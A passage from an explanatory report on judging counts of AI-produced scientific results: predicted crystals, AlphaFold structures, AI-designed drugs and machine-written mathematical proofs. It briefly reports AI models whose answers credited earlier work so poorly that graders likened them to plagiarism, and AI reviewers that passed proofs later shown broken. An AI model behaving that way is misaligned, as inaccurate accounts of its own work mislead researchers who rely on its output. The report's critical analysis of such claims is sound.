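*Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports that Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and that reviewers checked the re-analysis. The team upheld 36 of 40 successes and judged the other four inconclusive. They dropped the forty-first compound because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They write that they meant "novel" as new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". In the paper's title, "inorganic materials" has replaced "novel materials".

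The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 percent. But a summary line below the abstract in the PubMed Central copy still gives 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, so people will probably keep quoting the old figure.

Part of the gap between three correct products and 36 comes from the definition of success. The corrected paper counts a product as correct if it is the target or a partly disordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder can change a compound's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The two groups also still interpret some of the X-ray patterns differently. Much less disagreement remains about novelty, since the corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

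The A-Lab still made about two target compounds a day with very little human help, which is an achievement in automation. But the claim of "41 new materials in 17 days" was premature confirmation, which means declaring an acceleration claim true on evidence that would look much the same if it were false. The report would have been much the same if the robot had remade known compounds and its software had failed to recognise them. The critique appeared within four months, but the correction took more than two years.

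### A rough deflated count

These results can be used to estimate roughly how many materials on GNoME's list could be made. About 343,000 of the 384,870 entries contain none of the six radioactive elements named in the audit. If laboratories could make 63 percent of those, as the A-Lab did with its targets, the count would fall to about 216,000. The real rate is probably lower, because Szymanski and colleagues chose targets that were easy to handle.

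The count also depends on what "new" means. If a new material must have a structure with no known relative, the random sample of ten suggests that zero to about a quarter qualify, or up to 56,000. If any new combination of elements counts, most of the 216,000 could be new. The definition therefore affects the count more than the radioactive entries or the laboratory failure rate do, and a claim that doesn't define "new" can't be checked.

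Calculated stability doesn't help much in picking out the best entries. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between a target's calculated stability and whether the A-Lab made it. All of their targets were on the hull or very close to it, so the calculation may still be good at rejecting hopeless candidates. Of the 17 targets the A-Lab failed to make, 11 failed because the reactions were too slow, which a stability calculation doesn't predict.

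### What people have made and used

So far the calculations behind these databases have a clearer record of use than the crystals. Merchant and colleagues used GNoME's results to train a model of the forces between atoms, which can simulate a material much faster than DFT. They used it to predict which of 623 compositions not in its training data would conduct ions well, and checked the predictions against DFT-based simulations. A model like this can be useful even if nobody ever makes most of the crystals it was trained on.

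Laboratories have also begun to make crystals that AI designed. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, cite TaCr2O6, a compound proposed by Microsoft's MatterGen. Its measured resistance to compression was within 20 percent of the predicted value. This is better evidence than a long list of predicted crystals, because someone made the compound and measured a property that the designers had specified. But this is only one compound, and a good match on one property doesn't show that the compound is new or that anyone needs it.

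### Generated crystals against simple baselines

MatterGen is a generative model, which produces a whole crystal structure instead of altering a known one. To test whether such models do better than methods without generative AI, Szymanski and Bartel, who both worked on the A-Lab, compared four such models with two simple baselines. One baseline puts random elements into known structure types and keeps the formulas whose electric charges balance. The other, ion exchange, replaces some ions in a stable compound with ions that often take their place in known crystals.

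For each method, they collected 500 crystals that were not in the Materials Project and used DFT to test whether each was on the convex hull. The last column below is the share of crystals that are new multiplied by the share of new crystals that are stable.

| Method | New to the Materials Project | Stable, among the new ones | New and stable per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random elements in known structures | 98.6% | 1.4% | 14 |
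| Ion exchange | 72.4% | 9.2% | 67 |
| CrystaLLM | 98.2% | 2.4% | 24 |
| FTCP | 38.2% | 2.0% | 8 |
| CDVAE | 96.0% | 1.8% | 17 |
| MatterGen | 91.8% | 3.0% | 28 |

Ion exchange produced more than twice as many new, stable crystals as the best generative model. The differences among the generative models mean little, since rates of 3.0 and 1.8 percent amount to only 15 and nine crystals out of 500. Szymanski and Bartel trained MatterGen on a smaller dataset than it normally uses, to make the comparison fair. With more data, its stability rate rose to 5.4 percent, still below that of ion exchange. These results are from July 2025, and newer models may do better.

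MatterGen's developers had earlier reported that about 38 percent of its crystals were stable, unique and new. Szymanski and Bartel attribute most of the difference to the definition of stability. The earlier figure included crystals up to 100 millielectronvolts per atom above the hull, while theirs included only crystals on it. Laboratories do make some compounds that lie above the hull, so the looser definition has some basis, but rates under the two definitions aren't comparable. GNoME's 80 percent isn't comparable with either rate, because it applies only to candidates that its network had already selected.

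Generative models can produce new structure types, which ion exchange cannot. In this test, 8.2 percent of CDVAE's new crystals and 7.2 percent of MatterGen's matched no known type, but none of those crystals was stable. So the crystals that Cheetham and Seshadri would have considered novel would probably be the hardest to make in a laboratory.

Researchers can also use the models to look for crystals with a particular property. When the target was a band gap near 3 electronvolts (the band gap affects how a material conducts electricity and absorbs light), 61 percent of FTCP's new crystals came close, compared with 37 percent for ion exchange. However, only 3 percent of those FTCP crystals were stable, compared with 15 percent for ion exchange. When the target was extreme resistance to compression, 9.2 percent of FTCP's crystals reached it, compared with 15.4 percent of random crystals that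 had passed through a separate AI filter.

Filtering helped with stability too. Before running DFT, Szymanski and Bartel used a fast AI model to discard crystals that looked unstable. This raised the stability rate from 2.0 to 22.4 percent for FTCP and from 9.2 to 15.2 percent for ion exchange. AI may therefore contribute more by rejecting bad candidates than by proposing more of them, at least when researchers can run only a limited number of DFT calculations.

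### Questions to ask about a number of new materials

1. How many of the materials has someone only proposed, how many have passed a calculation, and how many has a laboratory made? If only one number is available, assume that it describes the earliest of these stages.
2. New compared with which list, and on what date? The ICSD and the Materials Project both omit many disordered compounds, so a crystal can be missing from both and still be well known.
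3. How far does the count fall if near-identical elements count as one? Anyone with the database can replace all the rare earths with one symbol, do the same for zirconium and hafnium, and count the distinct structures again.
4. How many entries use only elements that people can obtain and handle safely?
5. If a laboratory reports a new compound, did it test whether known compounds explain the X-ray pattern equally well? Leeman and colleagues also want a measurement of the product's chemical composition, which the A-Lab didn't make.
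6. How did the researchers choose the targets behind a success rate? A rate for compounds that survive in air and have cheap ingredients won't hold for a whole database.
7. How many new, stable crystals would ion exchange have found with the same number of DFT calculations?
8. Has anyone with no tie to the producers chosen a crystal from the list, made it, and found a use for it? A few dozen documented cases would be better evidence of faster progress than another million entries.

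## Judging predicted protein structures and drug candidates

AlphaFold is the best evidence that mass-produced predictions can help science, because outsiders often use predicted protein structures but have rarely found a use for predicted crystals.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In X-ray crystallography, the most common way to measure that shape, researchers grow crystals of the protein, put them in an X-ray beam, and work out the atoms' positions from how the rays scatter. To predict the shape, AlphaFold (here AlphaFold2, the 2020 version) needs only the sequence of amino acids, which laboratories can read cheaply from DNA. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms. If the amino acids at two positions tend to change together over evolution, those positions are probably close together in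 the folded protein, and many such clues narrow down the possible shapes.

### Two databases and a confidence score

Version 6 of the AlphaFold database holds 241,070,489 predicted structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. Version 4 held 214,683,829. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the database, added 65.7 million entries and removed 39.3 million to match changes in UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences. So 18 percent of the old predictions were removed without anyone showing that they were wrong. The other 175 million kept the same coordinates. The net rise of 26 million mostly reflects a longer list of known sequences and doesn't show that predictions have improved.

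The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures, reached 250,441 entries in March 2026, according to wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026). That is about one entry for every 960 predictions, but the PDB contains repeats too. Hill and Stein put the number of unique protein structures at around 130,000. Their 2025 copy of the archive shrank by 27 percent when they kept only one structure from each batch of near-identical ones that a team had deposited together.

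AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours would match those in a measured structure. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence and scores below 70 as low. Because the score is local, both halves of a protein can score above 90 even if AlphaFold has put them together at the wrong angle.

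### A billion years of PhD time

Hassabis's "billion years of PhD time" came from DeepMind's own figures. VentureBeat (2023) relays the company's reasoning that one structure can take a whole PhD and costs $100,000 on average, so 200 million predictions "potentially saved the equivalent of up to 1 billion years of research". That is five years per structure. Hassabis left out both "potentially" and "up to" in the March 2025 talk described in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*.

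Five years per structure is a high estimate. Fortune (2020) cites University of Toronto researchers who estimate about 12 months and $120,000 per structure, which would reduce the billion years to 200 million. Google DeepMind (2025) has since used the phrase "hundreds of millions of years".

A bigger problem is that nobody was going to do most of this work. The PDB released 17,589 new structures in 2025, according to RCSB PDB, the archive's American branch. At that pace, laboratories would need about 13,700 years to measure as many structures as AlphaFold has predicted. If AlphaFold had replaced every one of these experiments for five years, it would have saved the work on about 88,000 structures. At five years of work each, that is 440,000 years, or less than 0.05 percent of a billion.

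AlphaFold doesn't seem to have replaced many experiments, since the rate of deposits hardly changed. Laboratories weren't just finishing old projects, because more than 60 percent of the deposits near the end of Hill and Stein's sample used measurements made after AlphaFold's release. Deposits then reached a record 20,975 in 2025.

Structures that nobody had measured are also worth less on average, because biologists tend to start with the proteins they care about most. Hill and Stein studied about 547,000 proteins that UniProt's curators had selected as especially relevant. Only 14 percent had any papers in the curated literature from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers about structures. About 40 percent had a close relative with a measured structure, so predicting their structures added less information.

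Some of the unmeasured structures still turned out to be valuable. Hill and Stein describe the biochemist Andrea Pauli's attempt to find out how a zebrafish egg recognises sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, led her team to suspect that the protein joins two other sperm proteins in a complex that the egg recognises. Experiments supported the idea. The prediction was valuable because it suggested an experiment that worked, not because it saved five years of PhD time, which nobody had been planning to spend on Tmem81.

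### Predictions against measurements

The first strong evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy came from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet made public. The organisers score the predictions out of 100 and treat 90 as being as accurate as an experiment. Hill and Stein report that the winners' average rarely passed 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind didn't have the answers, so it couldn't have fitted its program to them. AlphaFold's accuracy was therefore a confirmed finding, meaning a result that has passed a test its producer did not control.

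A high average can hide errors in the details. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 102 predictions directly with X-ray data. The structures dated from December 2021 to May 2022, too late for AlphaFold to have trained on them. X-ray data give a map of where the electrons in a crystal are, and a good model puts its atoms where the map is dense. The team made its maps using AlphaFold predictions rather than the models that laboratories had published, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

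The published models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. Part of the gap came from predictions that were slightly bent or had whole sections in the wrong place. When Terwilliger and colleagues corrected for these distortions, the predictions' average correlation rose to 0.67.

They also checked whether the confidence score was a good guide to the error. The table shows how far atoms in the protein's backbone were from their published positions, in ångströms (Å). A typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The last row compares pairs of measured structures of the same protein in different crystal forms, which shows how much of the difference could come from the crystal.

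| Confidence score | Median error | Share more than 2 Å out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two measured crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score is informative, since the error rises as the score falls. But even at very high confidence, one position in ten is badly wrong for some purposes. An error of 1 Å hardly matters for comparing distantly related proteins, but it can matter a lot for fitting a drug molecule into a pocket, especially since AlphaFold2 predicts the protein without the drug or any other small molecule in place.

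Binding also depends on the side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone. Terwilliger and colleagues found that 20 percent of side chains predicted with moderate or high confidence differed from the published structure, and that the X-ray data clearly ruled out at least 7 percent. For pairs of measured structures, the figures were 6 and 2 percent. Errors were just as common among the amino acids that the original papers specifically discussed.

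The sample was easier than the database. In the test, 86 percent of amino acids scored above 90, but in human proteins only 36 percent do, and 42 percent score below 70. If the error rates in the table held for human proteins, about 42 percent of amino acids would be off by more than 2 Å, compared with about 13 percent in the test. That estimate is rough because few amino acids in the test had low scores. Many low-scoring regions also have no fixed shape, so it's unclear what a correct prediction for them would be.

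The confidence score makes a database with so many weak predictions usable. Someone who needs accurate positions can keep the 36 percent that score above 90 and expect about nine in ten of those to be within 2 Å. Earlier prediction programs were right only about half the time, according to Fortune (2025), and biochemists couldn't tell in advance which predictions to trust.

The curators of the AlphaFold database now filter predictions by confidence before adding them to the count. In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues predicted more than 31 million complexes, in which two proteins bind to each other, and added the 1.8 million with high confidence. The smaller number is much more useful, although it still rests on the software's own estimate of its accuracy, not on laboratory tests.

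### What researchers did with the predictions

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) examined AlphaFold's effect on later research for the Innovation Growth Lab, in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, using data on 5 million academic papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They compared work that cited AlphaFold, directly or through a chain of citations, with ordinary structural biology and with other recent advances in the field. For individual researchers, they also matched people with similar earlier records.

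Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures, and those structures were less similar to known structures. But these researchers published only 2.5 percent more papers, and laboratories published 5.1 percent more. Paper counts can therefore understate a tool's effect as well as exaggerate it.

Papers that built on AlphaFold were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers who built on it saw no significant increase in such citations.

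Ampudia Vicente and Richardson don't claim to have shown cause and effect, since adopters may differ from other researchers in ways the matching missed, and researchers can cite AlphaFold without using it. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

AlphaFold's adopters solved 45 percent more structures, but Hill and Stein found almost no change in the total. The data fit two explanations. One is that AlphaFold made its adopters more productive. If a fifth of structural biologists had adopted it and each solved 45 percent more structures because of it, the total would have risen by 9 percent, which could be hard to spot in quarterly counts. The other is that AlphaFold mainly attracted people who were already solving more structures, in which case the total wouldn't have risen at all.

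Hill and Stein avoided the problem of who adopts AlphaFold by comparing proteins instead of people. Predicted structures added a great deal for proteins that had no measured structure in July 2021, when DeepMind released the first predictions, but little for proteins that already had one. Before the release, the number of papers grew at similar rates for both groups. Afterwards, papers on the proteins without a measured structure rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and the gap reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024.

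This is better evidence than a comparison of users with non-users, but it concerns only the difference between two groups. A biologist who switches from a famous protein to an obscure one widens that difference without adding to the total amount of research. Hill and Stein have good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, and weaker evidence that biologists learned more overall.

They also found that crystallographers were using AlphaFold's predictions in their experiments. X-ray data is easier to interpret starting from a similar structure, which used to be one that someone had measured. By early 2024, among crystallographers who used this method on a protein with no close measured relative and named their starting structure, more than half had started from an AlphaFold prediction. This also tests the prediction, since a badly wrong one usually won't fit the X-ray data.

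AlphaFold had advantages that many scientific predictions lack. Hassabis (2024) credits decades of experiments, which had produced about 170,000 measured structures to train on. CASP already provided a fair test, and each prediction came with a usable estimate of its error. DeepMind also released the predictions for free, so outsiders could try them on their own problems and discard the ones that failed. None of these advantages depends on having 241 million predictions. Biologists would probably have gained most of the benefit from a database a hundredth of the size, if it had covered the right proteins.

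### AI-designed drugs at each stage

Finding a protein's structure is a very small part of developing a drug. A structure costs $100,000, while ProMarket puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, mostly for clinical trials and the failures in them. In his Cambridge talk, Hassabis wondered whether AI could cut drug development from ten years to months, much as it had shortened the work of finding structures.

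A molecule proposed by software has to pass several stages of testing to become a drug. Chemists make it, and a laboratory tests whether it acts on the intended protein. Animal tests then look for poisonous effects. If regulators agree, a Phase 1 trial checks safety in a small group of people, a Phase 2 trial looks for a benefit in patients, and a large Phase 3 trial has to confirm the benefit before the drug can be approved.

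The number of molecules proposed is almost useless as a measure of progress, since it depends mainly on how long someone runs the software. Counts of laboratory results are a little better, but they need careful interpretation. Hill and Stein use ChEMBL, a public database of more than 24 million results from tests of how molecules interact with their targets. One protein, the target of many antidepressants, accounts for 16,113 of them. Drug companies keep much of their laboratory work private, so outsiders can't tell how many AI-designed molecules chemists have made or found to be active.

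Counts become more meaningful once trials begin, though they still disagree. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites a count of 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development, or about 1 percent. AI Plus Info reports more than 173 AI-originated programs in early 2026 but doesn't make clear who counted them. The two figures can't be used to calculate growth because they may count different things. A program may be one drug for one disease, so a molecule tested against two diseases could be counted twice, and "AI-originated" could include drugs for which AI chose only the target.

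The best-known success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which analyzed companies built around AI and found that 80 to 90 percent of their molecules succeeded in Phase 1. ProMarket, which attributes the analysis to Boston Consulting Group, reports that it covered about two dozen molecules and that the success rate in Phase 2 was about 40 percent.

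| Stage | Latest figure for AI-designed drugs | Drugs in general |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | No meaningful total | No meaningful total |
| Made, and active in the laboratory | No public total | No public total |
| In trials | 67 molecules, or more than 173 programs | 6,147 drugs |
| Success in Phase 1 | 80–90% | 40–65% |
| Success in Phase 2 | About 40% | About 40% |
| Through Phase 3 | None as of 2025 | |

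If these rates hold, about 34 of every 100 AI-designed drugs that enter Phase 1 would reach Phase 3, compared with 16 to 26 of every 100 other drugs.

The sample of AI-designed drugs is too small to rely on. If 21 of 24 molecules passed Phase 1, the true success rate could plausibly be from 68 to 97 percent, and the low end is close to the best historical rate. Fewer molecules had finished Phase 2. If four out of ten succeeded, the true rate could be from 12 to 74 percent, so AI-designed drugs might be much better or much worse than others at this stage.

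A good Phase 1 result is also limited evidence that AI finds better medicines, because a molecule that does nothing could pass a safety test. AI companies may have chosen well-studied targets that were unlikely to cause unexpected safety problems. Not all of their drugs have proved safe. In August 2025 the software and drug company Schrödinger halted its drug SGR-2921 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs.

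The best-documented trial of an AI-designed drug is probably that of rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In the trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20 millilitres. The result is encouraging, particularly because the trial assigned patients at random, but the groups were small and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. According to the paper, AI-discovered drugs have failed in Phase 2 about as often as others, and none had yet got through Phase 3.

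So one could cite Phase 1 results to claim that AI-designed drugs succeed almost twice as often as others, cite Phase 2 results to claim that they do no better, or claim that none has completed the Phase 3 trials needed for approval. Each claim has some support. The first makes the best headline, and Shroff (2026) put the Phase 1 figure in the title of *Artificial intelligence designed drugs Hit 90% Phase I success rate in trials* two years after the original analysis.

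The last of these claims can also mislead. Hill and Stein say a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and most AI-designed molecules are much younger than that, so we would expect few or no approvals by now even if AI had made the early stages much faster.

Claims about speed also depend on which stages are measured. Suppose a drug normally spends four years in the laboratory and six in trials, and AI cuts the four years to one. The company can truthfully say that it found the drug four times as fast. But if the drug passes its trials, patients get it after seven years instead of ten, which is about 1.4 times as fast.

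A fairer test would follow every AI-designed molecule that entered Phase 1 in a given year, including those that companies quietly dropped. Researchers could then compare the share that got through Phase 2 with the share for other drugs that entered trials in the same year for the same diseases. To detect a rise from 40 to 60 percent reliably, they would need about 100 drugs in each group, several times as many as the 2024 analysis covered.

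## Judging counts of machine-written proofs

Testing a drug candidate takes years of trials, but a computer can check a proof in hours if someone writes it in the right form. Mathematics is therefore the best place to see what happens when checking results takes almost as little effort as producing them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an AI model, many with proofs that a computer could check. Such a check can establish that a proof is correct, but people still have to work out whether it answers the intended question, whether the answer was already known and whether it matters.

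### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a programming language. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The same rules apply whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and however long it is.

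An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the gap with a warning. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports a "sorry" count of zero for ten OpenAI proofs, so they have no such gaps. But authors can also add their own assumptions, called axioms, and anyone who adds the theorem itself as an axiom can prove it in one line. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) therefore leaves readers to also check the axioms, the result from an independent kernel, and the wording of the theorem. Kernels can have bugs, and Lean's website announces a public comparison of independent proof checkers.

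In the earlier worked example, 10,000 ideas produced 160 true papers and 490 false ones. If the ideas were theorems and every proof had to pass Lean, Lean would reject the 490 false papers without an expert reading any of them.

### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author claims. For non-negative whole numbers, for example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the formula a − b + b = a is false when a is 3 and b is 5. A statement can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes, but in a research paper this problem can be hard to notice.

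AI systems often translate both the statement and the proof into Lean, and *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) warns that such translation is not always reliable. A Lean proof is therefore only partly a confirmed finding. Anyone can check the proof by rerunning the kernel, so the producer doesn't control that test, but the producer does choose the statement.

A correct formal statement may still answer a different question from the one people care about. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. The proof concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, but most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without one. Mathematicians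 had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month. Part of the review was to compare the Lean statement with the mathematical claim.

### Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, and Weil deleted the post.

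Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but it doesn't add to the number of problems mathematicians have solved. Lean would not have caught the mistake of counting these solutions as new, because it would accept correct proofs for all ten problems without comparing them with the literature.

The mistake is easy to make because lists of open problems usually include some that don't belong. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, collected conjectures from recent preprints and used one AI model to keep those that seemed open. A second model then rejected 337 of the remaining 2,261, or 15 percent.

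Later results on Erdős's problems were new. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved his unit-distance conjecture, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that the ten results OpenAI published in August include solutions to problems 146 and 180 on Bloom's list.

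But a new theorem can rest on other people's ideas. OpenAI first said that nobody had made progress on the main result for the problems in the August release for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Jenne and colleagues describe a similar problem in First Proof, a test in which experts graded AI answers to ten unpublished research questions. At least seven questions received a passing answer, but several answers credited earlier work so poorly that the graders would have called it plagiarism if a human had written them.

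### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published the 722 October manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, so counting all 722 overstates how many problems the model worked out. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

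*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 percent. It also reports that 42 percent have a complete Lean proof.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts released | 722 |
| Manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three | 719 |
| Families of related results | 372 |
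| Problems OpenAI claims to have solved completely | about 234 |
| Families whose main result has a complete Lean proof | about 156 |

*Primes between 8th powers?* applies the 42 percent to all 722 manuscripts, which would give about 303 formalised results instead of 156. The percentage refers to main results, according to both Leech and colleagues and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

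The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, puts all the zeros that matter on the centre line of a vertical strip, where the real part is 1/2. Previous proofs had excluded zeros only from a sliver of the strip that keeps narrowing with height. The proof from OpenAI's model, if correct, excludes every zero with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, every zero below 1/8, together a quarter of the strip. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mistranslation. This result did not come from OpenAI's usual procedure, so the three-hour average doesn't indicate how much effort it took.

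Other manuscripts claim to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, about the limits of what computers can approximate, and to settle the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. Another claims that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other manuscripts from the same release. If each of the three independently had a 90 percent chance of being correct, the whole argument would have a 73 percent chance.

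OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that about half of the results were released without full verification. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

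### What people have checked so far

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The company also revised 14 others. It said an internal audit had found the errors, though Infobae's November report credits outside experts. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

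Very few people had read the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals (0.4 percent) are a poor measure of the error rate. Closer checking has found much higher rates. The developers of OSVerify, an AI tool that checks ordinary written proofs, ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports that the tool found a nontrivial mistake in every one and that human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Mathematicians can often repair a flawed proof of a true theorem, so the number of papers with mistakes can be much larger than the number with false results.

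*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also shows why AI review is weaker than Lean. The mathematician Q. Tang had GPT-6 Pro draft a proof of a conjecture, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke it. Anyone counting favourable reviews would have accepted a broken proof.

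Human experts have examined only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

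Buzzard's count of seven out of 30 is one person's quick judgment, but we have no better measure of importance yet. Leech and colleagues mention that the release claims to solve 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems drew up that ranking.

Other researchers have begun to use the zeta result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) builds on OpenAI's argument to exclude a larger region and supplies its own Lean proofs. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses the result to lower the upper bound on a constant that is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had already proved that the constant is at most 0.2. The paper presents its lower figure as conditional on OpenAI's theorem because independent mathematicians had not confirmed the theorem. Work like this shows that the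 theorem is useful if true. Only the first paper works with the proof itself, so a count of papers that cite the theorem would overstate how often anyone has tested it.

### Counting the failures

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a model fails. OpenAI at least reported that it had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families amount to roughly 9 percent of its attempts. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve too. He also points out that until OpenAI releases the model, nobody outside the company can verify that single prompts produced most of the results (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

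Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, fixed the list of 68 open problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set before the attempts began, so nobody could leave out the failures. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship public model, solved two of them within the set budget, and the reported total across all attempts is five.

Jenne and colleagues gave three OpenAI models, ending with GPT-6 Astra Pro, up to three attempts at each of 200 randomly chosen recent conjectures. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. Of these, 84 percent passed a review by another copy of the same model, but no expert checked any of the answers. The median attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the model.

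| Problems | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's 68 Erdős problems, within the budget | 2 solved | 3% |
| Epoch's 68 Erdős problems, all attempts | 5 reported solved | 7% |
| OpenAI's roughly 4,000 problems | about 234 complete solutions claimed | 6% |
| 200 random conjectures | 125 answers proposed | 63% |
| 200 random conjectures | about 105 answers passed AI review | 53% |

The high rates in the last two rows mostly reflect what mathematicians count as a conjecture. Some conjectures are famous, while others are guesses that an author adds at the end of a paper and may never have tried hard to prove. About 60 percent of the counterexamples that passed review from the first two attempts were standard examples that a specialist would try early on. Some exploited careless wording. One was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture's author had probably meant to exclude. Lean would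 also accept such a counterexample, because it refutes the conjecture as written, even though it doesn't answer the mathematical question.

Solving even two of the 68 Erdős problems on a limited budget is impressive, since mathematicians had left all of them unsolved. The low rate therefore doesn't show that AI contributes little. To show that AI sped up progress, one would need to know how many of the 68 problems mathematicians would have solved in the same time without it, and nobody has measured that.

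### AI use in mathematics preprints

Mathematicians are also using AI in their own papers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts the mathematics preprints whose authors disclose that AI did substantive work, such as building a proof or formulating a problem. The share rose from 1.39 percent in March 2026 to 14.09 percent in the first 20 days of August. The share with any confirmed use, including help with language and formatting, rose from 4.75 to 24.14 percent.

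Part of this rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use. But the share of preprints with only minor uses tripled, from 3.36 to 10.05 percent, while the share with substantive use rose tenfold. A general increase in willingness to disclose should have raised both shares by about the same factor, unless authors had been especially reluctant to admit that AI helped with a proof.

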